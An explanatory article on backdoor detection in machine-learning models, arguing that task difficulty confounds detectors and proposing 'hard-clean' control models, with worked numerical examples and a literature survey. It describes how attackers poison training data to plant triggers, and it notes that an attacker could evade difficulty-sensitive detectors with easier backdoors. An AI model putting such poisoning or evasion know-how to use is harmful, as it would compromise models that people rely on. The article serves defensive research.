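# Task difficulty as a confound in backdoor detection, and the hard-clean control

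## Backdoors, detectors and learning difficulty

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small pattern of pixels. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A backdoor detector is a program that looks for a signature, which is a measurable property of a model, training example or training run that the detector's designers treat as a sign of a backdoor. Researchers usually test a detector on a mix of backdoored and clean items and count how often it tells them apart.

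That test can mislead. Suppose a team trains fifty clean image classifiers and fifty backdoored ones, stopping each run when the model reaches a set accuracy. The clean models need about twenty passes through the data and the backdoored ones need thirty. The team's detector measures how far each model's weights (its adjustable numbers) have moved from their starting values, and it separates the two groups perfectly. But weights tend to move further in longer training, so the detector may be responding to the backdoor or only to the extra ten passes, and the team can't determine which from this experiment. Training length is a confound here, meaning a factor that differs between the compared groups and could produce the result by itself. If the backdoored models took longer because they had something harder to learn, a fairer comparison is with a hard-clean control, a backdoor-free model trained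 on a task of matching difficulty.

The case is invented, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar one. The detector there scores the weight changes that come from fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the highest one among a set of held-out clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate, the setting that governs the size of each weight update, scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so both raised false alarms. When the researchers rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models, the false alarms fell from two in six clean models to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. Part of the original score had therefore tracked the size of the weight changes. The two cases are only partly comparable, because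 learning rate is a training setting rather than a measure of task difficulty, but in this one too a score meant to detect backdoors had responded to how the models were trained.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For example, an attacker might take 30 photographs of stop signs from a traffic-sign classifier's training set of 1,000 photographs, paste a small red polygon onto each, and change their labels to "speed limit". During normal training, the network learns to read signs from the other 970 photographs, and it learns from the 30 poisoned ones to classify a stop sign with a red polygon as a speed limit sign.

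*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes similar models. TrojAI studied backdoor detection, and its early rounds used synthetic street scenes with a traffic sign and a coloured polygon. The programme's testers often put the polygon on other signs too and left those labels correct. The model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon, because the polygon alone did not predict the label. That is plausibly more to learn than a simple association between a patch and a label.

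*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of three measures of a backdoor attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Altering 30 of 1,000 examples gives a rate of 3%, the default in the paper's experiments on text classifiers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen label. Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the sign classifier labels 190 of 200 polygon-bearing stop signs "speed limit" and reads 970 of 1,000 untouched signs correctly, its attack success rate is 95% and its clean accuracy is 97%. An attacker wants both to be high, because a model that fails at its ordinary task is unlikely to be used.

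There is no general answer to whether poisoning makes training longer. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports, from experiments on image classifiers, that a classifier has to become more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already highly complex, which suggests longer training. But the poisoned examples themselves can be easy to learn, and in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) the loss on them fell faster than the loss on clean examples. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes software for building test models that ends each training run according to the model's loss on clean data, so a backdoored model can have had more or less training than a clean one in the same collection. In its experiments, the trigger's location and rotation did not affect the number of training passes, but this is little evidence about the difference between backdoored and clean models.

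### What a detector judges

Detectors differ in what they pass judgement on, and so in what their users must have in hand.

Someone who holds the training set can check whether an attacker altered each example, though this often requires the means to train a model on the data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 27 defences by their inputs. Those that screen data before training generally take the suspect dataset and a small set of examples known to be clean, while some that work during training take only the suspect dataset.

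A buyer who downloads a finished model usually cannot get the training data, which is why TrojAI, as Reese and colleagues explain, concentrated on judging whole models after training. Its test team built 19,264 models during the programme, about half with backdoors. Some model-level detectors need only the weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) presents one that looks for anomalies in a network's final layer. Others need a few clean inputs. The method in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) passed 80% detection accuracy with ten clean images per class, compared with 5,000 per class in the original training set.

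Yan and colleagues tested two families of model-level detector, trigger inversion and meta-classifiers. Trigger inversion searches for a phrase or pattern that pushes clean inputs towards a single label, and treats finding one as evidence of a backdoor. It requires the model and some correctly labelled clean data. A meta-classifier takes more work because the defender must first train many models (100 in their experiments, half of them backdoored) and then fit a second classifier that sorts models by statistics of their weights. This classifier will use whatever distinguishes the two halves, so if the backdoored models were also trained for longer, it can use the effects of longer training as readily as those of the backdoor.

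The operator of a deployed model may want to stop a triggered input as it arrives. This requires running the model on the input, usually with some clean inputs for comparison. STRIP, for example, blends the incoming image with other images and measures how much the predictions vary. Its designers assumed that a trigger overrides an image's natural features, so the prediction barely changes whatever the image is blended with.

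The clean items that make a test demanding depend on what the detector judges. For a detector of poisoned examples, they are hard clean examples, which are unaltered, correctly labelled training examples that the model is slow to fit. For a detector of backdoored models, they are clean models that had to learn something hard. For a detector that checks inputs at run time, they would be unusual inputs that contain no trigger.

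### False positive rate and AUROC

Most detectors produce a score and flag an item when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that are flagged. It should be reported alongside the detection rate, because a detector that flags every model catches every backdoor. Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored. The detectors had false positive rates of 4%, 17% and 0%, and caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models, respectively.

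AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Reese and colleagues recount that teams with reasonably accurate detectors then spent their time adjusting the stated probabilities, and the programme switched to AUROC because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

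AUROC and the false positive rate depend on the models tested as well as on the detector. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With the threshold at 0.65, the false positive rate is zero. Now suppose the detector and the backdoored models stay the same, but the three clean models are replaced with ones that were harder to train and that score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The backdoored model now scores higher in only five of the nine pairs, so AUROC drops to 0.56, and the detector wrongly flags one of the three clean models at the same threshold.

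Published rates therefore depend on the clean items used to measure them, though this condition goes unstated. The false positive rate of under 4% in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* applies to the clean networks in that study. TrojAI's testers deliberately trained their models to high accuracy because detectors kept raising false alarms over ordinary misclassification. Some tests use very few clean models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the threshold for one model family, Qwen, is based on a single held-out clean model.

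### Measuring learning difficulty

Learning difficulty is how much training a given model needs to fit a task or an example. There are several ways to measure it.

A researcher can measure the difficulty of a whole task from its training curve, either by recording the loss after a fixed number of steps or by counting the steps until the model reaches a fixed loss. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and a step is one update of the weights. The two measures can rank tasks differently. Suppose task A has a loss of 0.5 at step 1,000 and reaches 0.1 at step 10,000, while task B has a loss of 0.7 at step 1,000 but reaches 0.1 at step 4,000. Task A is easier as measured by loss at step 1,000, but task B is easier as measured by steps to a loss of 0.1.

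For single examples, a common choice is EL2N, the size of the prediction error early in training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(\mathbf{w}_t, x) - y \rVert_2$$

where $p(\mathbf{w}_t, x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network with weights $\mathbf{w}_t$ gives for input $x$ at step $t$, and $y$ is the correct answer written as a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over training runs, ten of them in their experiments. With three classes and the first one correct, an output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an error of about 0.37, and a confident mistake such as (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) about 1.21. The score is cheap. As *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) points out, it needs no extra passes over the data if the program logs its predictions while it trains.

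*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) follows each example throughout training and counts a forgetting event each time the network gets it wrong after getting it right at the previous check. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training examples were never forgotten in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the researchers randomly relabelled a fifth of CIFAR-10, the relabelled images were among the most forgotten. A high count can therefore mean either a hard image or a wrong label, and anyone collecting hard clean examples has to check which.

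All these numbers depend on the model and the training recipe. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, state that an example's difficulty can be defined only relative to the rest of the data, the model and the training algorithm. In their experiments, for most scoring methods, the scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to tell without error which of two network designs had produced them. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), a very low learning rate made it impossible to tell nearly all examples apart by when the network forgot them.

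Paul and colleagues, by contrast, found that EL2N scores from one architecture could guide the pruning of training data for another, and concluded that the ranking is a property of the dataset. The two findings can be reconciled, because discarding the easier half of a dataset requires only a rough ordering, which can hold across architectures even if many individual images change rank. The result of Kwok and colleagues is more relevant to a comparison that matches particular examples on difficulty.

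The proxies also disagree moderately with one another. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.56 between how late the network first learned an example and how often it forgot it. When Kwok and colleagues trained the same network 40 times and averaged the scores, however, a single shared component accounted for about 85% of the variation across measures. The scores therefore seem to measure mainly one thing, but a single run measures it poorly. Even with scores averaged over five runs, the typical example's rank shifted by 3 to 10% of the dataset's size when they repeated the process.

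The amount of noise depends on the score and the setting. Toneva and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.89 between forgetting counts from different random seeds. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), on fine-tuned image classifiers, finds agreement of only 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs about which examples are fragile, though this is for a fitted rate of forgetting, which the paper describes as a poor estimate of decay. One response is to pool measures. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages forgetting, EL2N and several others, on the grounds that each captures a different aspect of difficulty. Pooling may well give a broader measure of difficulty, but it doesn't replace repeated runs, because when Kwok and colleagues ranked examples by the component the scores share, the rankings were about as unstable as those from an average single score.

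## How task difficulty can look like a backdoor

Let B be whether a model has a backdoor, D how hard its training task was to learn, and S the signature, which is the score a detector computes. The detector's designers want S to depend on B. If S also depends on D, and the backdoored models in a test differ from the clean ones in D, some of the gap in scores between the two groups comes from difficulty.

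### Confounder or mediator

Suppose a team plants backdoors in models that recognise 100 kinds of traffic sign and compares them with existing clean models that recognise only ten. The 100-sign task is harder, so the backdoored models might have received higher detection scores even without the poisoned data. Difficulty is then a confounder, because it comes from the choice of base task (the ordinary job that a model learns) and not from the backdoor. The team can fix this by training both groups on the same base task.

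That fix fails when the backdoor itself makes training harder. A model that learns ten kinds of sign plus a rule about red polygons has more to learn than a model that learns only the signs. Difficulty is then a mediator, meaning a step on the causal path from the backdoor to the score:

$$B \rightarrow D \rightarrow S$$

Here the backdoor really does cause the gap in scores, and a detector that picks up the gap does find the backdoored models in the test. But other things that make training harder would also raise the score, such as more classes, finer distinctions between them, or a dataset full of exceptions. A detector whose score rises with D will tend to flag clean models trained on hard tasks, whether D was a confounder or a mediator in the original test.

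Even when difficulty mediates between a backdoor and a detector's score, the detector can still help an auditor who has the vendor's data and training recipe. The auditor can train clean models on the same task and has reason to be suspicious if the vendor's model appears to have learned something harder than the clean models did. For someone who downloads a model from a stranger, the same result is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because they don't know what difficult but legitimate material the stranger taught the model. If a detector depends on difficulty, an attacker may also be able to evade it by choosing a backdoor that is easier to learn.

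### The random-label experiments

The clearest evidence that difficulty alone changes a trained network comes from experiments unrelated to backdoors. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked why very large networks do well on data they have not seen. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the other settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.78% on the test images, about chance for ten classes. With true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but got 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

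Since only the labels changed, the differences in training come from the task. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, and then fell quickly. Overall training time rose by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor, and rose further as they corrupted more of the labels. Whether a network could fit random labels also depended on the training settings. Another network, AlexNet, fitted them almost perfectly under the standard set-up but failed to converge when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

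Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that the slowdown isn't always small. They replaced some of the training images with random noise and counted the passes through the data that a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding data or shrinking the network lengthened training much more for the noisy datasets than for the real one. The two papers are compatible if the slowdown is modest when a network has spare capacity and grows as the data use up that capacity.

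Arpit and colleagues also trained a small network for a single pass through the data, from 100 random starts. On real data, it consistently classified many images correctly and many others incorrectly. When they replaced the images with random pixels, accuracy varied between images about as much as chance would produce. Ordinary datasets therefore contain hard examples, so a clean task can be hard without added noise.

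Later work partly explains these results. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) explains the slowdown mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training speed depends on how the labels line up with certain directions determined by the training inputs, and true labels line up better with the directions that the network learns quickly. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels leaves structure in the network as well as noise. Its experiments trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on fresh images from the same collection. Depending on the set-up, the first stage sped up or slowed down the second, and the paper attributes the slower cases to specialisation in the later layers. A network that has fitted a hard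 task with no trigger can therefore carry structured changes, which a detector might pick up.

Researchers still debate why such networks generalise at all, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) opens its discussion of the question with Zhang and colleagues' results. Their experiments are useful for backdoor detection because they provide pairs of networks that have the same architecture, recipe and training accuracy, and no backdoor, but differ in how hard their task was. However, a network trained on random labels is an extreme case: it is useless on new images, so nobody would deploy it. The experiments can show that difficulty affects a given property of a network, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be for a realistic hard task.

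### From difficulty to signature

The simplest way task difficulty can look like a backdoor is by lengthening training. If a team stops training at a fixed loss or accuracy, a harder task takes more steps, and the extra steps leave traces such as larger weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues explain why the weights grow in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017). Once a classifier gets every training example right, the usual loss can approach zero only if the network's outputs keep growing, which requires larger weights. The final size of the weights therefore mostly reflects how long training ran. If the team instead stops after a fixed number of steps, the harder task tends to end with a higher loss and less confident outputs. The stopping rule therefore helps determine which signatures difficulty affects.

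Harder tasks also move the weights further from their starting values. In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks on MNIST digits to the same target in every run, which was for the output for the labeled digit to exceed every other output by at least 10 on at least 99% of the images. The distance from the starting weights grew with the share of wrong labels, and it grew faster for larger training sets. Distance also grew with the amount of data when all the labels were correct, typically in proportion to a power of the number of training examples $m$ between $m^{0.25}$ and $m^{0.4}$. At those rates, a clean model trained on ten times as much data would end up 1.8 to 2.5 times as far from its start, and a detector that scores distance could flag it for that reason alone.

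Unusually small and unusually large weight changes can both inflate a score. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the false alarms came from models trained with a low learning rate, but a model trained with twice the usual learning rate also had an inflated score, which fell from 23× to 11× when the researchers rescaled its weight changes. A plausible reason is that the method subtracts one model's weight changes from another's, so a change of unusual size in either direction leaves a large difference.

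Memorisation is harder to identify. Arpit and colleagues measured how much the training loss depended on each example. A few examples had a large influence in real data, while nearly all did in random data. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that networks mostly learn shared patterns early in training and mostly memorise later. A backdoor is partly like a memorised exception, because the network must label some inputs in a way that contradicts everything else it has learned about them. A detector that looks for traces of memorisation might therefore flag backdoors, but it might equally flag a clean dataset with many rare cases.

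A network that has fitted noise also has more decision boundaries close to its data. Arpit and colleagues estimated this from the share of images whose predicted class they could change by altering the pixels imperceptibly. The share was higher for networks trained on random labels or random pixels. In datasets with partly random labels, it rose steeply as the network moved from fitting the real patterns to fitting the wrong labels. This could matter for trigger inversion, but the link is speculative because Arpit and colleagues allowed a different alteration for each image, while trigger inversion needs a single pattern that works on most of them.

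Task difficulty can also make a network look backdoored by raising its sharpness, but it does so less dependably. A trained network is sharp if small changes to its weights raise the loss a lot. In experiments reported in *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019), the share of random labels varied from none to all, and the networks that fitted random labels tended to be sharper on a measure that corrects for the scale of the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues, using a measure sensitive to that scale, found that random labels gave sharper networks in their larger settings but less sharp ones in their smaller settings.

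Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* why unadjusted sharpness measures can mislead. In a common type of network, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output unchanged but can substantially change the measured sharpness. They also found that the size of the test perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice of curvature statistic. They studied generalisation rather than backdoors, but anyone building a detector based on sharpness would face the same choices, and the detector could respond to difficulty under one definition of sharpness but not under another.

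Difficulty can affect confidence even when two networks have the same loss. A network's margin on an example is the gap between its output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) compares networks trained on true and random labels that reached similar losses. The network with random labels reached its low loss by growing its weights, and its margins were much smaller once the researchers rescaled the weights to a standard size. Neyshabur and colleagues divided several measures of weight size by the margin and found that the result was always higher for random labels, and that the gap widened with more training data. A detector that adjusts for the size of the weights would be affected by this difference, while one that looks only at raw confidence on the training data could miss it.

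### An easy trigger can make the whole task harder

All of this assumes that backdoored models have the harder task, which isn't always true. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* finds that individual poisoned examples can be quick to learn. This is compatible with the finding in *Backdoor Learning Curves* that the model as a whole may have to become more complex.

The trigger makes poisoned images easy to fit. They all have the same patch and the same label, so the network only has to recognise the patch, which is much easier than recognising a stop sign in the rain. But the patch also adds a rule to the overall task, because the network must still learn to classify ordinary signs and must also learn to override that classification when the patch is present. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) takes a related view, analysing backdoor attacks in terms of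 a model's capacity to memorise.

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after adding a visible patch to 10% of the images in each class and relabelling them, an attack known as BadNets. They estimated how much information about each input the network's last hidden layer retained. The poisoned images formed their own cluster early in training, as expected of a shortcut. But the network also retained more information about them than about clean images through the end of training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network encoding both the patch and the original object.

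Other attacks gave different results. With Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, the retained information about poisoned images fell almost to zero. With BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, the network's predictions were about as certain on poisoned images as on clean ones, but predictions on poisoned images became less certain when Liu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1%. With Blend, they were less certain even at 10%. So backdoors do not always move these quantities in the same direction. The study also cannot separate the effect of a backdoor from that of difficulty, because it compares poisoned and clean images within backdoored models and has no clean model trained on a harder task.

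If a backdoor made training easier, the difference in difficulty could hide the backdoor from a detector. Say the backdoor directly raises the detector's score by 0.5, but also makes training easier, which lowers the score by 0.5. The backdoored and clean models would then have the same average score, and the detector would look useless. Matching the two groups on difficulty would reveal the 0.5 difference, so matching doesn't always make a detector look worse.

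### What a hard-clean control can show

A hard-clean control is a model trained without a backdoor on a task that is as hard to learn as the backdoored model's, by a stated measure of difficulty. For example, if the measure is the number of steps needed to reach a target loss, and an ordinary clean model needs 4,000 while the backdoored model needs 6,000, the control is a clean model whose task also takes about 6,000. The control should have the same architecture and training recipe as the backdoored model, so that matching the difficulty doesn't introduce another confound, such as a different learning rate.

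No published study appears to use the term "hard-clean control", but the idea is less new. Neyshabur and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether each of their measures differed between true and random labels, although they wanted the measures to differ and a backdoor researcher would want them to stay the same.

If the hard-clean models score about the same as the easy-clean ones, and the backdoored models score higher than both, then difficulty, as measured, doesn't explain the detector's success. This is good evidence for the detector, but it doesn't establish that the score tracks the backdoor, because the groups may still differ in some other way. For example, the poisoned training set contains images with pasted patches, and a clean model trained on images with harmless patches might score just as high.

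If the hard-clean models score as high as the backdoored ones, the detector can't distinguish a backdoor from an equally hard clean task. Its earlier success against easy-clean models may still be useful to an auditor who knows the task, but that success isn't evidence that the detector responds to anything specific to backdoors. If the hard-clean models score between the easy-clean and backdoored ones, difficulty accounts for part of the gap.

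The hard-clean models could also score higher than the backdoored ones. This may be because the hard-clean task was harder than intended, which can be checked. If it wasn't, the detector is probably responding to some other feature of that task, and testing a second hard task of a different kind would help to show this.

Choosing a harder task in advance and training new clean models on it is a safer way to make a control than searching existing clean models for ones that trained slowly. A clean model that trained slowly on an easy task usually did so for a reason other than task difficulty, such as a low learning rate or an unlucky start, and that reason may itself affect the score.

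### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A team trains four groups of models, with and without a backdoor, on an ordinary task and on a harder one. The team chose the harder task so that a clean model finds it as difficult as a backdoored model finds the ordinary task plus the backdoor. The detector's scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 and these means:

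| Base task | No backdoor | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 (easy-clean) | 2.0 |
| Harder | 1.8 (hard-clean) | 2.8 |

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUROC depends only on the gap between the means:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{backdoored}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The usual test compares backdoored models on the ordinary task with easy-clean ones. The gap is 1.0 and the AUROC is about 0.96, which most people would call a good detector. Against the hard-clean models the gap is only 0.2, and the AUROC drops to about 0.64.

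Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 1.0 measures how much planting a backdoor changes the score of a model trained on this task. It is the same for both tasks, since 2.8 is also 1.0 more than 1.8. An auditor who knows the base task and can train clean models on it for comparison should use this number. The 0.2 measures how much a backdoor changes the score beyond what an equally hard clean task would. This number matters to a researcher who claims to have found a signature of backdoors as such, and to a buyer who doesn't know what the model's trainer taught it. If the effects of difficulty and of the backdoor add up, 0.8 of the original gap came from difficulty and 0.2 from other effects of the backdoor.

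Comparing backdoored and clean models on the harder task doesn't control for difficulty, because the backdoor makes that task harder still. The team might find an AUROC of 0.96 again and wrongly conclude that the detector works regardless of difficulty. If the effects are additive, a clean model that was as hard to train as the backdoored models in that row would score about 2.6, and the gap between them would again be 0.2.

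A careless choice of groups could make the detector look better than it is, even by the auditor's standard. Comparing backdoored models on the harder task with easy-clean models gives a gap of 1.8 and an AUROC above 0.99, but 0.8 of that gap comes from the difference in difficulty between the base tasks.

The false positive rate depends on the share of clean models that have hard tasks. With a threshold of 1.6, the detector catches 84% of the backdoored models on the ordinary task and flags 7% of the easy-clean models, but it also flags 69% of the hard-clean ones. If one clean model in ten has a hard task, the overall false positive rate is about 13%, nearly double the rate in the usual test. Raising the threshold until the detector flags only 5% of the hard-clean models lowers the detection rate on the ordinary task to about 13%.

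The team could also easily miss a gap as small as 0.2. With six models in each group, it would detect the difference only about one time in seven at the usual 5% significance level, and otherwise might wrongly conclude that the detector responds only to difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need roughly 63 models in each group.

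## Theory: when a backdoor can be told from other learned structure

A hard-clean control tests one detector against one kind of difficulty. Theory can address whether any detector could reliably separate backdoors from the other unusual things that models learn, and without further assumptions, none can.

### A trigger can be a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these images was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. Yet every altered image was a correctly labelled and fairly plausible picture of a cat. Someone who innocently collected photographs of cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset, and a network trained on it would have learned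 the same association.

If the attacker's dataset and the innocent collector's dataset are identical, they are equally difficult to learn, and the resulting models differ only through the randomness of training. Even with a control, no score computed from the data or the model can then show which dataset came from the attacker. The auditor would need outside information, such as where the images came from.

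Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, and others assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. Hard clean data could plausibly share some of these properties. A rare breed of dog might form its own cluster, and a batch of mislabelled photographs would not help the network classify the rest.

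### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether an image contains cat ears. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ other examples with that feature are in the training set. They measure the output by the margin, so a higher value means a more secure prediction of the example's label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

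$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If there are $p$ poisoned examples, the assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed amount, than every other feature that appears in exactly $p$ examples. Their strengths are compared at a set fraction of $p$, such as half.

They give two reasons for expecting this. First, a network trained on no poisoned examples should not respond to the trigger, and one trained on all $p$ should, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. Second, if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first. The second reason is reasonable if the defender wants to remove whatever an attacker could exploit, but an auditor who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data would still count a strong natural feature as a false alarm.

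A clean dataset can easily contain a strong feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where adding one photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while adding one that contains sky or grass changes little. In a dataset with no poisoned examples, the strongest feature is always a natural one. Their defence removes the highest-scoring examples, 10% of the training set in most of the experiments, without first deciding whether an attack took place, so on clean data it would discard natural examples.

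However, a feature can be hard to learn without being strong. One that takes thousands of examples to learn is hard but weak, because each example adds little. A single unusual image may also be hard, but no other examples share what makes it unusual. The clean examples most likely to resemble poisoned ones are probably small groups of similar images that the network gets wrong until it has seen a few of them. A good control for this detector would contain such groups, and a dataset made hard by random label noise would be a poor substitute.

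To check the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight poisoned versions of the dataset. Estimates of the trigger's strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven cases. In the eighth, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, the AUROC was only 0.61. In that case, adding more poisoned examples no longer changed the output, probably because the network had already learned the trigger. When they trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUROC rose to 0.99. So a trigger can also violate the assumption by being too easy to learn. These calculations used the true list of poisoned examples. The practical algorithm, which has to search for them, reached between 0.74 and 0.96.

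### Spare capacity

Another approach is to ask how much room a model has for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analyse two-class tasks that some available classifier can solve without error. They assume that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors and that the trigger doesn't change an input's true class.

Manoj and Blum consider sets of inputs that ordinary data essentially never falls into, such as stop signs with red polygons on them. They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of this kind that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true labels on ordinary data with probability 1. They prove that a backdoor attack of the kind they study is possible exactly when this capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one.

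One of their examples makes the connection with difficulty clear. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier can switch between the two labels at most $d$ times as the input increases. The true labels switch $s$ times. Giving a single point the wrong label takes two switches, one on each side of it, so the memorisation capacity is at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-s}{2} \right\rfloor$$

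If $d$ is 10, the formula guarantees room for four such points when the true labels switch twice, but only one when they switch eight times. A more complex clean task therefore leaves less guaranteed room for a backdoor, though the formula is only a lower bound.

Extending the example shows how a hard clean task could look like a backdoored one. A classifier trained on a task with two switches plus one trigger point switches four times, and so does a classifier trained on a clean task with four switches. A detector that measures how much capacity a model has used would give both the same score. But the backdoored classifier makes two of its switches around a point where ordinary data never fall. To use that difference, the auditor has to know what ordinary data look like.

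Telling a backdoor from other learned structure is harder in practice than in theory, because an auditor sees only a sample of the clean data. Manoj and Blum count rare clean examples as part of the task because they have some probability of occurring in clean data, while triggered inputs have none. But if one clean image in 10,000 belongs to a rare subtype, a sample of 1,000 clean images has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The subtype would then look as unfamiliar to the auditor as a trigger.

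Manoj and Blum also prove that a learner can sometimes detect poisoning from the difficulty of fitting the training set. In the linear case, suppose that a straight boundary separates the clean classes by a known margin and that the trigger moves inputs no further than that margin. With enough poisoned examples, no classifier can fit the training set with the expected margin, which reveals the attack. A related method trains a classifier to give the same answer under every patch that should not change the label. Poisoned examples contradict the clean ones under this rule, so the training loss stays high. In trials on MNIST, the loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

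Both guarantees require that the clean data can be fit perfectly. A clean dataset with some wrong labels, or with classes closer together than the learner assumes, would be flagged as if it were backdoored.

### Detecting a trigger by re-learning the model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who judges one input at a time and has a full description of the model. They define success through a game between an attacker and a defender:

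1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$, which answers 0 or 1, from a known class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

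The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could pick a function that already has an exception at that input and create $f^*$ by removing it. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which each function answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The defender could then do no better than guess, because a natural exception and a planted one can look identical. Drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen $f$ solves this problem, because the draw is unlikely to land on one of $f$'s own exceptions.

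To test a suspect input, the defender takes a random sample of inputs, records the received function's answers, and learns a new function from them to predict the answer for the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the received function's answer. If the backdoor affects few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so the re-learned functions tend to give the clean answer.

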